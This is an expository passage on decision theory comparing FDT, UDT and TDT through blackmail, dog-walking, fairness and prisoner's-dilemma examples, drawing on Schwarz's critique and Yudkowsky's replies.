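Much of Schwarz's case against FDT concerns its disregard for observations, and that part applies equally to UDT. In his main example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the threat has already arrived, but he admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

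Whether FDT or UDT recommends paying depends heavily on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer threatens everyone it expects to pay. A payer loses $1, while a refuser loses $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer mistakes them for a payer. Refusing is better only if this happens to fewer than one refuser in a million, so an FDT or UDT agent would pay a blackmailer who was wrong 1% of the time. A reader made this point without the figures. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying, but his argument requires only one possible blackmailer accurate enough that FDT would recommend refusing.

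Schwarz reconstructs another reader's example, which involves no threat. Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog and later asks him to give $9 back, although she can't make him. She paid him $20 instead of $10 only because she had worked out beforehand that FDT would tell him to return the money, which amused her. If FDT recommends returning the $9, Fred ends up with $11, and if it doesn't, he ends up with $10. FDT therefore tells him to return the $9, even though he already has the $20. UDT1 gives the same advice if its prior includes both ways Alice might have acted. Fred's choice has the same structure as leaving $1,000 behind in front of two full boxes, but it is harder to feel that he is winning.

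Yudkowsky and Soares measure success by the utility an agent can expect before it knows which situation it will face. They claim FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" dilemma, one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that dilemma. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does, which seems unfair but depends only on behaviour. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist would call even Newcomb's problem unfair, since the result also depends on what is already in the box.

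The optimality theorem for modal UDT makes part of this claim precise by defining fairness as provable extensionality. The punishing copy is one of the "evil" problems described earlier. But the definition excludes problems in which a predictor searches for proofs about the agent, and FDT is mainly meant for problems with predictors.

A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a prisoner's dilemma that is a problem for the whole family of theories. Omega runs TDT players that can't modify themselves, and the agent submits another player, whose code the others can read. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Each of Omega's players is equally likely to face another TDT player or the submitted one. If the agent submits a CDT player, a TDT player expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting,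 so it cooperates and the CDT player gets 6, whereas a submitted TDT player would get only 5. Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside the class of problems TDT was meant for, because the TDT players respond to how the submitted player makes its decision as well as to the decision itself. He also wondered whether they might defect against any CDT player, to discourage people from submitting one. Whether this would work depends on who commits first, which he listed as another open problem.
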